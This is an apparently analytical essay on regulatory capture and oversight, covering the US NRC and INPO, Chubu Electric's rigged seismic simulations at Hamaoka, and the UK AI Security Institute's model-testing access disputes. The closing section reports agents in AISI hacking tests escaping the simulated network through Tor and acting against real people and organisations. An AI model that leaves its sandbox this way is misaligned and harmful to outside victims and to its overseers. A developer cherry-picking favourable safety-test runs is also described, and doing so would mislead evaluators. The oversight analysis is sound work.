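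INPO sends teams to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO decides on them. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, INPO reports confidentially to the company and can take the matter to the company's board if the plant does not improve. Its pressure can lead to new executives or even a shutdown, and its ratings affect insurance. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. At a yearly conference, INPO also shows the chief executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

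Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, judged this self-regulation surprisingly successful, even though INPO looks easy to capture on paper because its members run it and share its view of the world. Much of the reason, as the title suggests, is that an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, so each company wants the others to be strict, whatever it would like for itself. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* also gives this as the industry's motive for committing to INPO.

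INPO is also backed by a government regulator, the NRC, which can take away a licence when INPO cannot. A company that resists its peers still has to satisfy the NRC. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. It is hard to tell how much of the later improvement in American plants came from INPO and how much from the NRC, partly because INPO keeps its reports confidential.

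### Captured or overcautious?

Critics continued to accuse the NRC of serving the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure when it did not have to. The report also quotes an NRC spokesperson who said in 1984 that the agency had created generic safety issues deliberately to accommodate the industry. The second remark is more useful because it concerns the purpose of a specific practice, which the Kemeny Commission had already criticised, but two remarks are weak evidence about a whole agency. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) found that a sizeable part of the NRC's workforce did not trust its management. Such distrust can discourage staff from raising problems, but bad management could cause it without any industry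 influence.

The opposite complaint is that the NRC's excessive caution has stifled nuclear power. President Trump based a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), on this complaint. He contrasted the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. He also objected that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, which in his view rewards long reviews.

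The reactor count proves little by itself. The NRC was already the regulator in the last years of the boom, and Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames the slump on cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. Stein has better evidence of slowness. He calculates that since 2019 the commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, when their own procedures allow 18 to 60, and that they met the standard in only a fifth of votes. But the delays do not always reflect caution. One of Stein's examples is a cybersecurity rule, proposed in 2017, that the commissioners ignored for years and then withdrew, so the delay spared the industry a new requirement.

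Both complaints may be partly true, because they concern different companies. The NRC could be lenient with utilities that already run reactors and slow with newcomers who want to build unfamiliar ones. This would benefit the established utilities and fit Stigler's theory of regulation, but it would still take evidence to show that they had sought it.

Congress partly agreed with critics who thought the NRC was too slow. In the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, it told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. Judi Greenwald, who heads a pro-nuclear think tank, says the agency was already licensing faster before the White House intervened.

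### How the NRC lost its independence

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulatory actions to a White House office for review. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026) reports that the public now sees a draft NRC rule only after the NRC and the White House have agreed on it, and that the president decides if they cannot agree. The review has covered routine matters such as the annual fee rule. It has also delayed some changes that companies were waiting for. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still under review in February 2026.

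The executive order of 23 May 2025 went much further. Trump gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and 18 months to decide on each application to build and operate a new reactor. The NRC also had to reorganise and cut staff in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting office, and shrink its committee of outside experts to the minimum the law allows. If DOE or the Defense Department had tested a reactor design and shown that it worked safely, the NRC was to review only new risks from commercial use, not those the departments had already addressed.

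Trump argued that the NRC protected people from trivial risks and ignored the downsides of doing so. Other sources of energy also cause harm, such as pollution, and he wanted to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 for economic and security reasons. He rejected the NRC's assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) described the aim as balancing safety against these benefits. The order also made it national policy to maintain the country's reputation for nuclear safety. The comparison with other energy sources is reasonable, since not building a reactor may keep a coal plant running, but it does not explain why the White House should approve the NRC's draft rules.

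*DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025) describes a meeting held that May, soon after the order. Three unnamed people who knew of the meeting said that Adam Blake, DOGE's representative at the NRC, said the agency would be expected to give "rubber stamp" approval to reactors that DOE or the Defense Department had tested. That September, David Wright, who had chaired the NRC at the time of the meeting, told senators that he had heard a similar remark from Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer, and had answered that the NRC did not rubber-stamp anything. Another person familiar with the discussion said Wright had misdescribed it, and that Cohen had only proposed that the agencies review safety at the same time. Although these remarks are disputed, the written order is not, and it already restricts what the NRC may re-examine.

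On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said it had not given a cause, which the law required. A White House spokesperson replied that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Camacho and Behr's sources said the NRC's top career official was forced out. A lawyer who had just been DOE's acting general counsel became the NRC's general counsel, and he also sits with Cohen on a committee that steers the NRC's reform. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of DOE or the White House. Two DOE officials said Blake had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific matter.

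Hanson's dismissal conflicted with *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal without cause. On 29 June 2026, the court overruled that precedent six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to remove the officials who use it. He argued that this power keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

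The court's ruling covered only the Federal Trade Commission, and the same day it upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protections against removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), similar protections at other agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) goes further and treats the NRC as an ordinary executive agency. That seems right in practice, because the NRC writes binding rules, which the court counted as executive power, and Hanson had already been gone for a year.

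### What the NRC has changed since

In March 2026 the NRC voted to cut the hours of its standard inspections by 38%. It kept two resident inspectors at every plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explained that plants had performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took many hours and found very little. This is a serious argument, but an inspection that finds little may still be the reason a company keeps its equipment in order.

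The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that NRC staff had proposed a combined engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners, at the urging of the new chairman, Ho Nieh, chose one every three years. The staff also wanted to fold the inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems into smaller checks, but the commissioners kept it, though less often and with a team of two instead of four. The NRC will eventually stop staging mock attacks on plants and instead watch an exercise that the company runs itself. It will also record fewer minor findings, so a fall in their number after 2026 will be poor evidence that plants have become safer.

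Meanwhile the agency has lost many of the people who did this work. In *Nuclear Power*, the congressional watchdog GAO counted a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Companies competed for the same workers. The losses could widen the expertise gap as the NRC expects many applications for new kinds of reactor.

### Industry capture or political control?

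Stein argues that the NRC was never fully independent of politics and that Congress did not intend it to be. Presidents have long appointed commissioners to tighten or loosen rules, including to expand them after Fukushima. He thinks independence from the nuclear industry matters most, along with protection for the NRC's staff and outside experts. The Kemeny Commission's proposal supports part of this argument. The commission wanted the president to be able to dismiss the head of the agency to make a lax regulator stricter. A future president could use the *Slaughter* ruling in the same way.

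Most of what has happened since 2025 fits political control better than industry capture. The president published his instructions, and voters can hold him responsible for them. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted looser rules and faster licensing, resigned in 2025. She gave family reasons, but people who knew of her conversations said she was angry at being passed over as chair and was either protesting or expecting to be fired. If the industry had controlled the commission, it would have had little reason to push out someone with her views.

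Companies could still have captured the NRC indirectly, by influencing the White House's instructions to it. Camacho reports that prominent technology investors and allies of Trump had campaigned for faster permits, and that reactor start-ups have gained a great deal from the new policy. Under Carpenter and Moss's requirements, this shows a motive and a benefit, but proving capture would also take evidence that the companies' efforts changed the policy of a president who already wanted more nuclear power, and that the change harmed the public. The same evidence of influence and harm would be needed to show that companies had captured the testing of AI models through the White House.

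Political control can do as much damage as capture if it produces unsafe decisions. Whatever the president wants, the law still requires the NRC to provide reasonable assurance that it is adequately protecting the public. If the NRC licensed a reactor that failed this standard, it would be acting against the public interest as Congress defined it, whoever had asked for the licence. A court could overturn the licence, but probably only after the NRC had granted it. Rules against hiring former regulators would not prevent pressure from a president. Congress could require more than a bare majority of commissioners to approve certain decisions, which is one of the options that the Congressional Research Service lists.

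It has also become harder to tell who influenced a decision. The White House reviews draft rules before they are public, and the commissioners have let their staff make most future changes to the inspection system, which the staff may announce in notes that are not always published. On 18 September 2026 Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the NRC, wrote to Nieh about a rewrite that by then covered 47 regulations. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published their letter. They were especially worried about a proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. DOE had abandoned that principle in January, partly to advance its talks with the NRC about relaxing the standard. Kaptur and Murray asked for every formal objection by NRC staff and the commissioners' votes, and asked under what circumstances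 the agency would restore a requirement it had removed.

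## Falsified earthquake data at Japan's Hamaoka plant

Japan's post-Fukushima regulator, the NRA, sits outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power and can keep a reactor shut until the company shows that it is safe. Chubu Electric, the country's third-largest utility, still misled the NRA for years about how strongly an earthquake could shake the Hamaoka plant. Hamaoka is on the Pacific coast, where seismologists expect a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Chubu shut the plant down in May 2011 at the prime minister's request, then applied to restart reactor 4 in February 2014 and reactor 3 in June 2015.

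### What a design-basis earthquake is

A plant's design-basis earthquake is the strongest shaking its engineers must design it to withstand. According to the Japanese industry body JAERO, a company sets it by picking out the earthquakes that would affect the site most and estimating the shaking from each in two ways. The simpler way uses a formula, fitted to records of past earthquakes, that estimates shaking from an earthquake's size and its distance from the plant. The other simulates how the fault would break. The company also allows for an earthquake from an unidentified source.

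For reactors 3 and 4, Chubu put the maximum acceleration at 1,200 gal, somewhat more than that of gravity. A lower figure can make earthquake-proofing cheaper and construction shorter (Adnkronos, *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*, 2026).

The fraud concerned the simulations. Nobody can know exactly how a fault will break, so the program fills in some details with random numbers, and each run produces a different wave. Chubu told the NRA that it ran the simulation 20 times for each case. It turned each wave into a response spectrum, a curve showing how strongly the wave would shake structures that naturally vibrate at different frequencies, and averaged the 20 curves. The "representative wave" was the one with the smallest total difference from the average across north–south, east–west and vertical movement.

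The NRA depended on these calculations because it ran no simulations of its own for the review. Its staff could question the assumptions, such as which faults Chubu had included and how deep they were. But Chubu's contractor ran the program, and the NRA saw only the waves that Chubu chose to present.

### How Chubu picked the wave it wanted

Chubu described two methods of cheating in its *Report on Inappropriateness in the Formulation of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026), which it gave the NRA in March. By 2012 at the latest, its staff were generating many sets (for example, 100) of 20 waves each. Each set's representative wave really was the closest to that set's average. The staff then chose only one set to submit. Anyone who checked that set would have found that it followed the rule.

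The second method began in 2018, after the NRA had made the review harder. At a meeting that May, the NRA told Chubu to assess an earthquake on a fault called A-17, close to the plant, and to assume that earthquakes on nearby faults could start at a depth of less than 8 km. Chubu changed the depth to 5 km and had to redo its calculations. When the staff found no suitable representative wave in any of their sets, they worked backwards:

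1. They put every wave from every set into a spreadsheet. With 100 sets, that made 2,000 waves.
2. They picked out the waves that stayed within a design curve that Chubu had already drawn up from the formula-based estimates.
3. They plotted those waves and chose a suitable one as the representative wave.
4. They searched all the waves for 19 others that would make the chosen wave the closest to the average.

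To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose the 2,000 waves range in strength from 800 to 1,600 and average 1,200. Twenty waves drawn at random would usually average about 1,200, so the representative wave would be about that strong. If the company wanted 1,000 instead, it could pick a wave of that strength and 19 others, some slightly weaker and some slightly stronger. The 20 would then average about 1,000, and the wave the company wanted would be the closest to the average.

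Chubu also used the second method for earthquakes in which two faults break together. The staff expected such strong shaking from these that they did not first look for a suitable set. They kept the waves that exceeded the design curve by no more than about 10%, and checked their choice with the designers of the plant's equipment and buildings. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, guesses that the aim was to avoid going far above 1,200 gal, and the procedure is consistent with that.

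Chubu explained its 20-wave rule to the NRA at a meeting in January 2019, when it was already using both methods.

### How the NRA found out

The NRA held its first meeting on Hamaoka's design-basis earthquake in July 2015 and broadly accepted Chubu's figure in September 2023. An expert panel in the plant's home prefecture took up the figure in January 2024 because the NRA had found it broadly appropriate, according to minutes published by Shizuoka Prefecture (2024). The NRA learned of the fraud only in February 2025, eleven years after Chubu's first application, from what Newsday describes as a whistleblower's tip.

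From August 2018, some staff in the responsible department at Chubu repeatedly objected that the documents did not describe what the department was really doing. Whistleblowers raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior management dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

The NRA had noticed a related problem in May 2018, when it complained that Chubu's documents on natural hazards kept leaving out necessary evidence. It let Chubu decide how to fix this. Chubu appointed an in-house expert to review the documents, but did not require the managers who approved them to check whether anyone had acted on the expert's comments.

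In May 2025 NRA staff asked Chubu to explain how it had set the design-basis earthquake. After the first meeting, the department assured Chubu's president that it could answer the questions on technical grounds. On 30 October, at the fourth meeting, the NRA asked for the contractor's original reports and for documents showing Chubu's instructions to the contractor. Within four weeks the department admitted to Chubu's compliance office that it had no reasonable explanation for the reports' contents. Chubu told the NRA in December and the public on 5 January 2026. The original documents revealed a problem that had gone undetected through years of review meetings, although by October the NRA also had a tip to guide it.

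The NRA may have lost some evidence by asking for explanations first. NEI Magazine reports that NRA inspectors later found Chubu had rewritten data after the questioning began, affecting 69 of the 225 sets under investigation. They also found that Chubu had asked its contractor to select favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up.

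### The outside committee's findings

Chubu had appointed a committee of outside lawyers to investigate, and published the committee's report on 14 September 2026. The committee found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Zhang (2026), also for Xinhua, reports that the committee could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived. Chubu had kept poor records throughout. In March the company had found written evidence of the second method in only three cases, although its staff remembered using it in 80. Staff had given the contractor instructions in meetings and emails instead of a detailed written specification.

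The committee thought pressure from the top might have pushed the staff into wrongdoing. Senior managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The committee did not link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, directly to the manipulation, but both resigned. Chubu also withdrew its applications to restart the two reactors, though it plans to apply again after reforming itself.

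*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026) reports that the company announced a special loss of 380 billion yen in October. It later disciplined seven former executives, though the penalties were modest compared with the loss. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay. Zhang, citing Japanese media, reports that NRA staff have put the violation in the most serious of four categories and that the authorities expect to penalise Chubu by the end of 2026.

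It is still unclear how far Chubu understated the shaking. In November Yamanaka told parliament that, according to a report, the figures were 10–20% too low. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member, objected that this described a single case that was neither the average nor the worst. He also asked for the chart behind Yamanaka's answer, and NRA staff sent him a version that an employee had redrawn with generative AI, with garbled text and altered curves. Yamanaka apologised and said the employee had wanted to make a blurred chart clearer. This account comes from Shimbun Akahata (2026), the newspaper of Tatsumi's party.

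### Deceived or captured?

A regulator deceived by a company's false evidence may still decide in good faith. A captured regulator would favour the company even if the evidence were true. Deception and capture can both lead to an undeserved approval, but how the regulator responds to damaging evidence helps to tell them apart.

The NRA's record in this case is fairly good. Before the tip, it had pressed Chubu to accept harsher assumptions about nearby faults, and Chubu invented its second method in response. After the tip, the NRA kept asking for the original documents until it got them. It also suspended its review and sent inspectors to the company. Its predecessor, NISA, had done little about the tsunami warnings for Fukushima Daiichi.

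Some critics think the NRA is also too close to the industry. Mitsuta (2026), in slides for the environmental group FoE Japan, complains that it meets repeatedly with the industry's association but never with critical experts or citizens' groups, and that it coaches companies through their reviews. She also cites a claim by a citizens' group that the NRA accepted Kansai Electric's assessment of an ageing reactor vessel at another plant, Takahama, without looking at the original data. Kamisawa questions the NRA's purpose if it makes a demand and then does not check how the company met it.

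These complaints may point to a shared worldview in which both regulator and company assume that companies report honestly. They do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because nobody has shown that Chubu or the industry worked to stop the NRA from checking. Chubu would also have had less need to falsify its data if the NRA had been willing to approve the plant anyway.

Of the six conditions, access dependence explains the most here. The NRA could have reduced it by using its legal powers to order reports from Chubu and inspect the company, but until the tip it relied in practice on what Chubu presented. It used both powers in January 2026. The expertise gap matters less, because NRA staff understood the faults well enough to challenge Chubu's assumptions, and even an excellent seismologist would struggle to tell from 20 well-chosen waves that the company had discarded 1,980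 others. Two other conditions, voluntary testing and a promotional home, were absent.

Independence and access to raw evidence are therefore separate protections. The NRA acted once it had the evidence, but for years it saw only what Chubu had selected. An AI evaluator with no ties to a developer could be fooled just as easily. If the developer ran a safety test 100 times and handed over only the most reassuring results, the evaluator would need to see the logs of every run or repeat the test itself to find out.

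### What the NRA has changed

The NRA has done more to investigate Chubu than to change its own reviews. In January 2026 it decided to send other nuclear operators a notice urging them to prepare their application documents properly, according to WISE International (2026). On 24 November Yamanaka told parliament that the NRA was considering making companies keep important data traceable. Shimbun Akahata reports that he ruled out cross-checks, in which the NRA would run its own analysis and compare the results.

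Tatsumi had asked for cross-checks because of the outside committee's report. By his account, the report said that those responsible had feared a cross-check most, and suggested that some of the misconduct would never have happened if the NRA had been running them. Traceable data would let an inspector follow a figure back to the contractor's original runs. But this helps only if someone checks the data, and Chubu was prepared to rewrite its records. Cross-checks need more staff and computing, though the NRA would not have to repeat all 225 assessments. Repeating a few chosen at random would have made both methods much riskier for Chubu.

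### Did the system work?

Reactors 3 and 4 never restarted, so the falsified figures in their applications never put anyone at risk. Chubu had to keep both reactors idle throughout the review and has now lost its applications, its leaders and a lot of money. The NRA had not finished its review when the tip arrived, so it might still have caught the fraud later.

This is a good argument for requiring approval before a plant can run, but a weaker one for the way the NRA reviewed the evidence. The NRA had already accepted the figure that Chubu rigged, and would have used it to judge the plant's equipment in the next stages of the review. It found the fraud because someone outside the NRA spoke up, after Chubu had ignored earlier internal warnings. According to World Nuclear News, 15 Japanese reactors have restarted since Fukushima. Nobody has shown that their operators did anything similar,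 but the NRA's reviews are weak evidence that they did not, because its review of Hamaoka missed this fraud.

Chubu may even have run a reactor on the basis of falsified data. An unnamed source told the Kyodo news agency that Chubu might have begun falsifying data after a 2009 earthquake shook Hamaoka's reactor 5 beyond its design limits. Chubu wanted to avoid an order to strengthen the reactor, according to the source's account, reproduced in nuclear-news' *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026). The regulator of the time approved the reactor's safety in late 2010, and it restarted in February 2011, about three months before Chubu shut the whole plant. The allegation rests on one source, and the outside committee concluded only that the falsification had begun by around 2012.

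At best, the approval requirement protected the public by keeping the reactors off long enough for a tip to arrive. AI developers rarely need approval to release a model, so a similar tip about their safety tests would probably come after people had started using it.

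## The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its researchers measure what the most advanced AI models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and how easily people can get around the safeguards. Japan's nuclear regulator could keep the Hamaoka reactors shut until it was satisfied with them, but AISI cannot stop a developer from releasing a model.

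### Status, budget and parent department

AISI has no statute of its own. It developed as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its staff are civil servants and its leaders answer to ministers. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), AISI is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release, reports of incidents, or a response from companies that disagree with its assessments. A government could also change AISI's task or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. Members of the US NRC had far more formal protection until the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling.

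DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026) put AISI's funding at £240 million within a four-year research budget that began in April 2026, or about £60 million a year. By then AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and signed access agreements with the major frontier developers.

DSIT, the department that houses AISI, was also responsible for growing the AI industry. It listed "growth and prosperity" as the first of its four aims and put AISI's work under the third, "technology you can trust". During the year it announced five AI Growth Zones to attract data centres and set up a Sovereign AI Unit to back British firms with up to £500 million, about twice AISI's four-year budget. It also formed a partnership with Google Cloud to modernise government computers and train civil servants, although Google is one of the developers whose models AISI was set up to test. A government profile,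 *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists both AI opportunities and AISI among the responsibilities of Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director.

This looks a lot like NISA's position inside METI. However, METI was promoting the same utilities that NISA supervised, whereas most frontier developers are American and DSIT's money was mainly for British firms. But a government that wants American companies to build data centres in Britain still has a reason not to annoy them. When AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Computer Weekly reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said such evidence would help "unlock its benefits for growth". The remark shows how a minister wanted to present AISI's work, but it isn't evidence that he changed any of it, and nobody has traced an AISI finding to pressure from DSIT. The Fukushima inquiry's case against METI had the same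 gap.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. Most of it merged with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that some parts had still not been assigned to a department. AISI's position is unclear. The Cabinet Office answered press questions about AISI in September, but AISI's website still listed it under DSIT on 30 November, when AISI's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). If AISI joins the merged department, its parent will be responsible for business and trade as well as technology.

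AISI may also acquire an industry to promote. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that AISI help British firms that test and certify AI systems win contracts at home and abroad. It cites a government estimate that this business could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and acknowledges that ministers would first have to widen AISI's mandate. AISI would then be promoting testers rather than developers, which is less of a conflict than the US Atomic Energy Commission had. But many of the testers' customers would be AI companies, which may avoid hiring testers known for harsh reports.

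### How AISI gets models and what it does with them

A developer that agrees to a test gives AISI the model, often before release. AISI's staff then try to find the limits of what it can do. In a typical hacking test, they put an AI agent in a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and ask it to find a protected piece of data. Commercial models come with filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. AISI can switch these off, so it sees abilities that an ordinary customer would not.

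AISI tells the developer about any weaknesses it finds, and the developer decides what to fix and when to release the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. This reporting is probably AISI's most useful work, but also the hardest to check from outside, because a company that ignored a private warning would have no duty to tell anyone.

British law does not specify what AISI must publish about a model. AISI releases some results under its own name and sometimes coordinates with the company concerned. In October 2026, for example, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the same incident on the same day. AISI can therefore publish a finding that a developer dislikes, but the people who decide whether to do so will need access to that developer's next model.

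The AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, makes the director responsible for "securing cooperation while maintaining independence and public trust" in dealings with developers. An NRC inspector has a much easier job in this respect, because a nuclear plant must let her in even if its managers disliked her last report.

If a developer refuses, AISI can wait for the release and then test the model. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists testing after deployment as part of AISI's normal work. But testing at that point is too late to prevent a dangerous release, and it works only if the developer sells the model to the public. In September 2026 Anthropic launched a model that it did not sell to the public.

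### The 2026 access dispute

In June 2026 the US government used its export policy to temporarily bar foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the Commerce Department was worried that people could bypass their safeguards. The government later lifted the ban, and by late July AISI was testing Mythos 5.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and let only approved American organisations use it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. AISI did test Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, that same week.

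Three more models followed on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Reports soon suggested that AISI would not get these either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Politico reported on 24 September that this was because the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, because "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Neither company would comment.

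The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when the first report appeared, so the interruption in Anthropic's case lasted at least 40 days. The second report also concerned only permission, and a developer with permission may still decline to give access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) included no confirmation from the companies or the White House.

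It is still unclear how much of this Anthropic chose. The official told Politico that the US had applied this policy to every new frontier model, which would also explain Mythos 5.1. AISI's test of Astra doesn't fit that account well, unless American agencies had already finished with Astra by then. The White House may have made its request weeks before Politico heard of it, or Anthropic may have held back Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative because of what happened in June.

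Under either explanation, AISI's access agreements with the major developers and its good reputation were of no use once a company or its government objected. AISI also could not test Mythos 5.1 as an ordinary customer instead, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain.

The White House's role in the dispute is closer to political control of the NRC than to regulatory capture. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic asked for the restriction, and the stated reason for it was American security. But British voters, whom AISI's testing is meant to protect, could not punish the White House the way American voters can punish a president who weakens the NRC.

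The Commons committee lists the lack of a legal power to demand models as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. Such a power would have made it harder for Anthropic to refuse by its own choice. It would have been less effective against the White House because, as the committee notes, the majority of the most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might have kept its model out of Britain.

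### Staff from the companies

Several of AISI's senior people used to work for the developers whose models it tests. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became AI adviser to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, and split her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and one of its research directors, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the institute. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor.

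Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026, had founded a start-up, advised Sunak's government and helped to set up AISI. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he took a part-time job in March 2026 as DSIT's adviser on AI and investment. Within five months he had moved from that job to running the body that looks for AI's dangers. His move is better evidence of the influence of AISI's place in a department that promotes AI than of ties to any one developer.

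The best-documented departures have been to government and a charity, not to developers. Adam Beaumont, the interim director before de Zoete, returned to GCHQ, the British intelligence agency he had come from. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on AISI's strategy, left to run a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. Junior researchers may well have gone to developers without it being reported, since their moves rarely make the news. Their future employment would matter most if they wrote up the test results.

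Britain's general rules can delay or restrict the jobs civil servants take after leaving government. The advertisement for AISI's director does not mention later work for an AI developer. It states that the successful candidate is expected to stay for three years, but this is not a contractual term.

AISI arguably could not do its job without these recruits. Few people know how to get a frontier model to perform at its best, and many of them learned how at a company that builds one. NISA, which lacked comparable experts, accepted a tsunami assessment method without checking it, whereas AISI writes its own tests. AISI also built Inspect, the software for running those tests, which other countries' institutes use.

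The recruits might also bring the group loyalty that Kwak described. Someone who spent years at OpenAI may, in good faith, give a former colleague's explanation more credit than it deserves. AISI's managers would have trouble noticing this if they had the same background.

AISI gains knowledge by hiring from developers, but testers who might later work for a developer have a reason to be lenient with it. Limits on the jobs staff can take after leaving AISI would reduce that incentive with little loss of knowledge, though they might deter some applicants who want to return to industry.

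### Pay and numbers compared with the nuclear regulators

AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and about 200 people in all. The NRC is far larger. It recently lost a net total of about 500 staff, more than twice AISI's workforce. It has about as many resident inspectors as AISI has technical staff, with at least two at each of some fifty American plants.

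The comparison is a little unfair to AISI, which needs fewer people because it does not license anything, write binding rules or punish anyone. It also deals with only a handful of developers, and has tested roughly one model a month since it began. But a reactor stays much the same for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful, while AISI's staff have to start learning again whenever a developer replaces its model.

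Like the nuclear regulators, AISI is weak on pay. It offered its new director between £100,000 and £162,500 a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that its salaries are lower than the private sector's, though they think it has recruited very well. It could still struggle, as the NRC has, to keep staff that companies also want.

AISI has partly avoided the Japanese habit of moving generalists from post to post. A chief research officer responsible for the science runs it jointly with a director who handles policy, security and operations. But the director needs to know the developers well enough to tell when they are being evasive, and three people have held that post in about a year. Ilott left for a promotion in 2025, Beaumont filled in, and de Zoete took over in August 2026.

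On balance, AISI's expertise gap looks narrower than NISA's was. Its specialists can run their own experiments rather than rely on a company's calculations, as the Hamaoka review did. AISI is mainly short of staff and time.

### Findings that developers would not have welcomed

On 28 July 2026 the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of the institute's test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, describes a hacking challenge that the institute had run 122 times with seven models, with their classifiers off and the internet available. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations.

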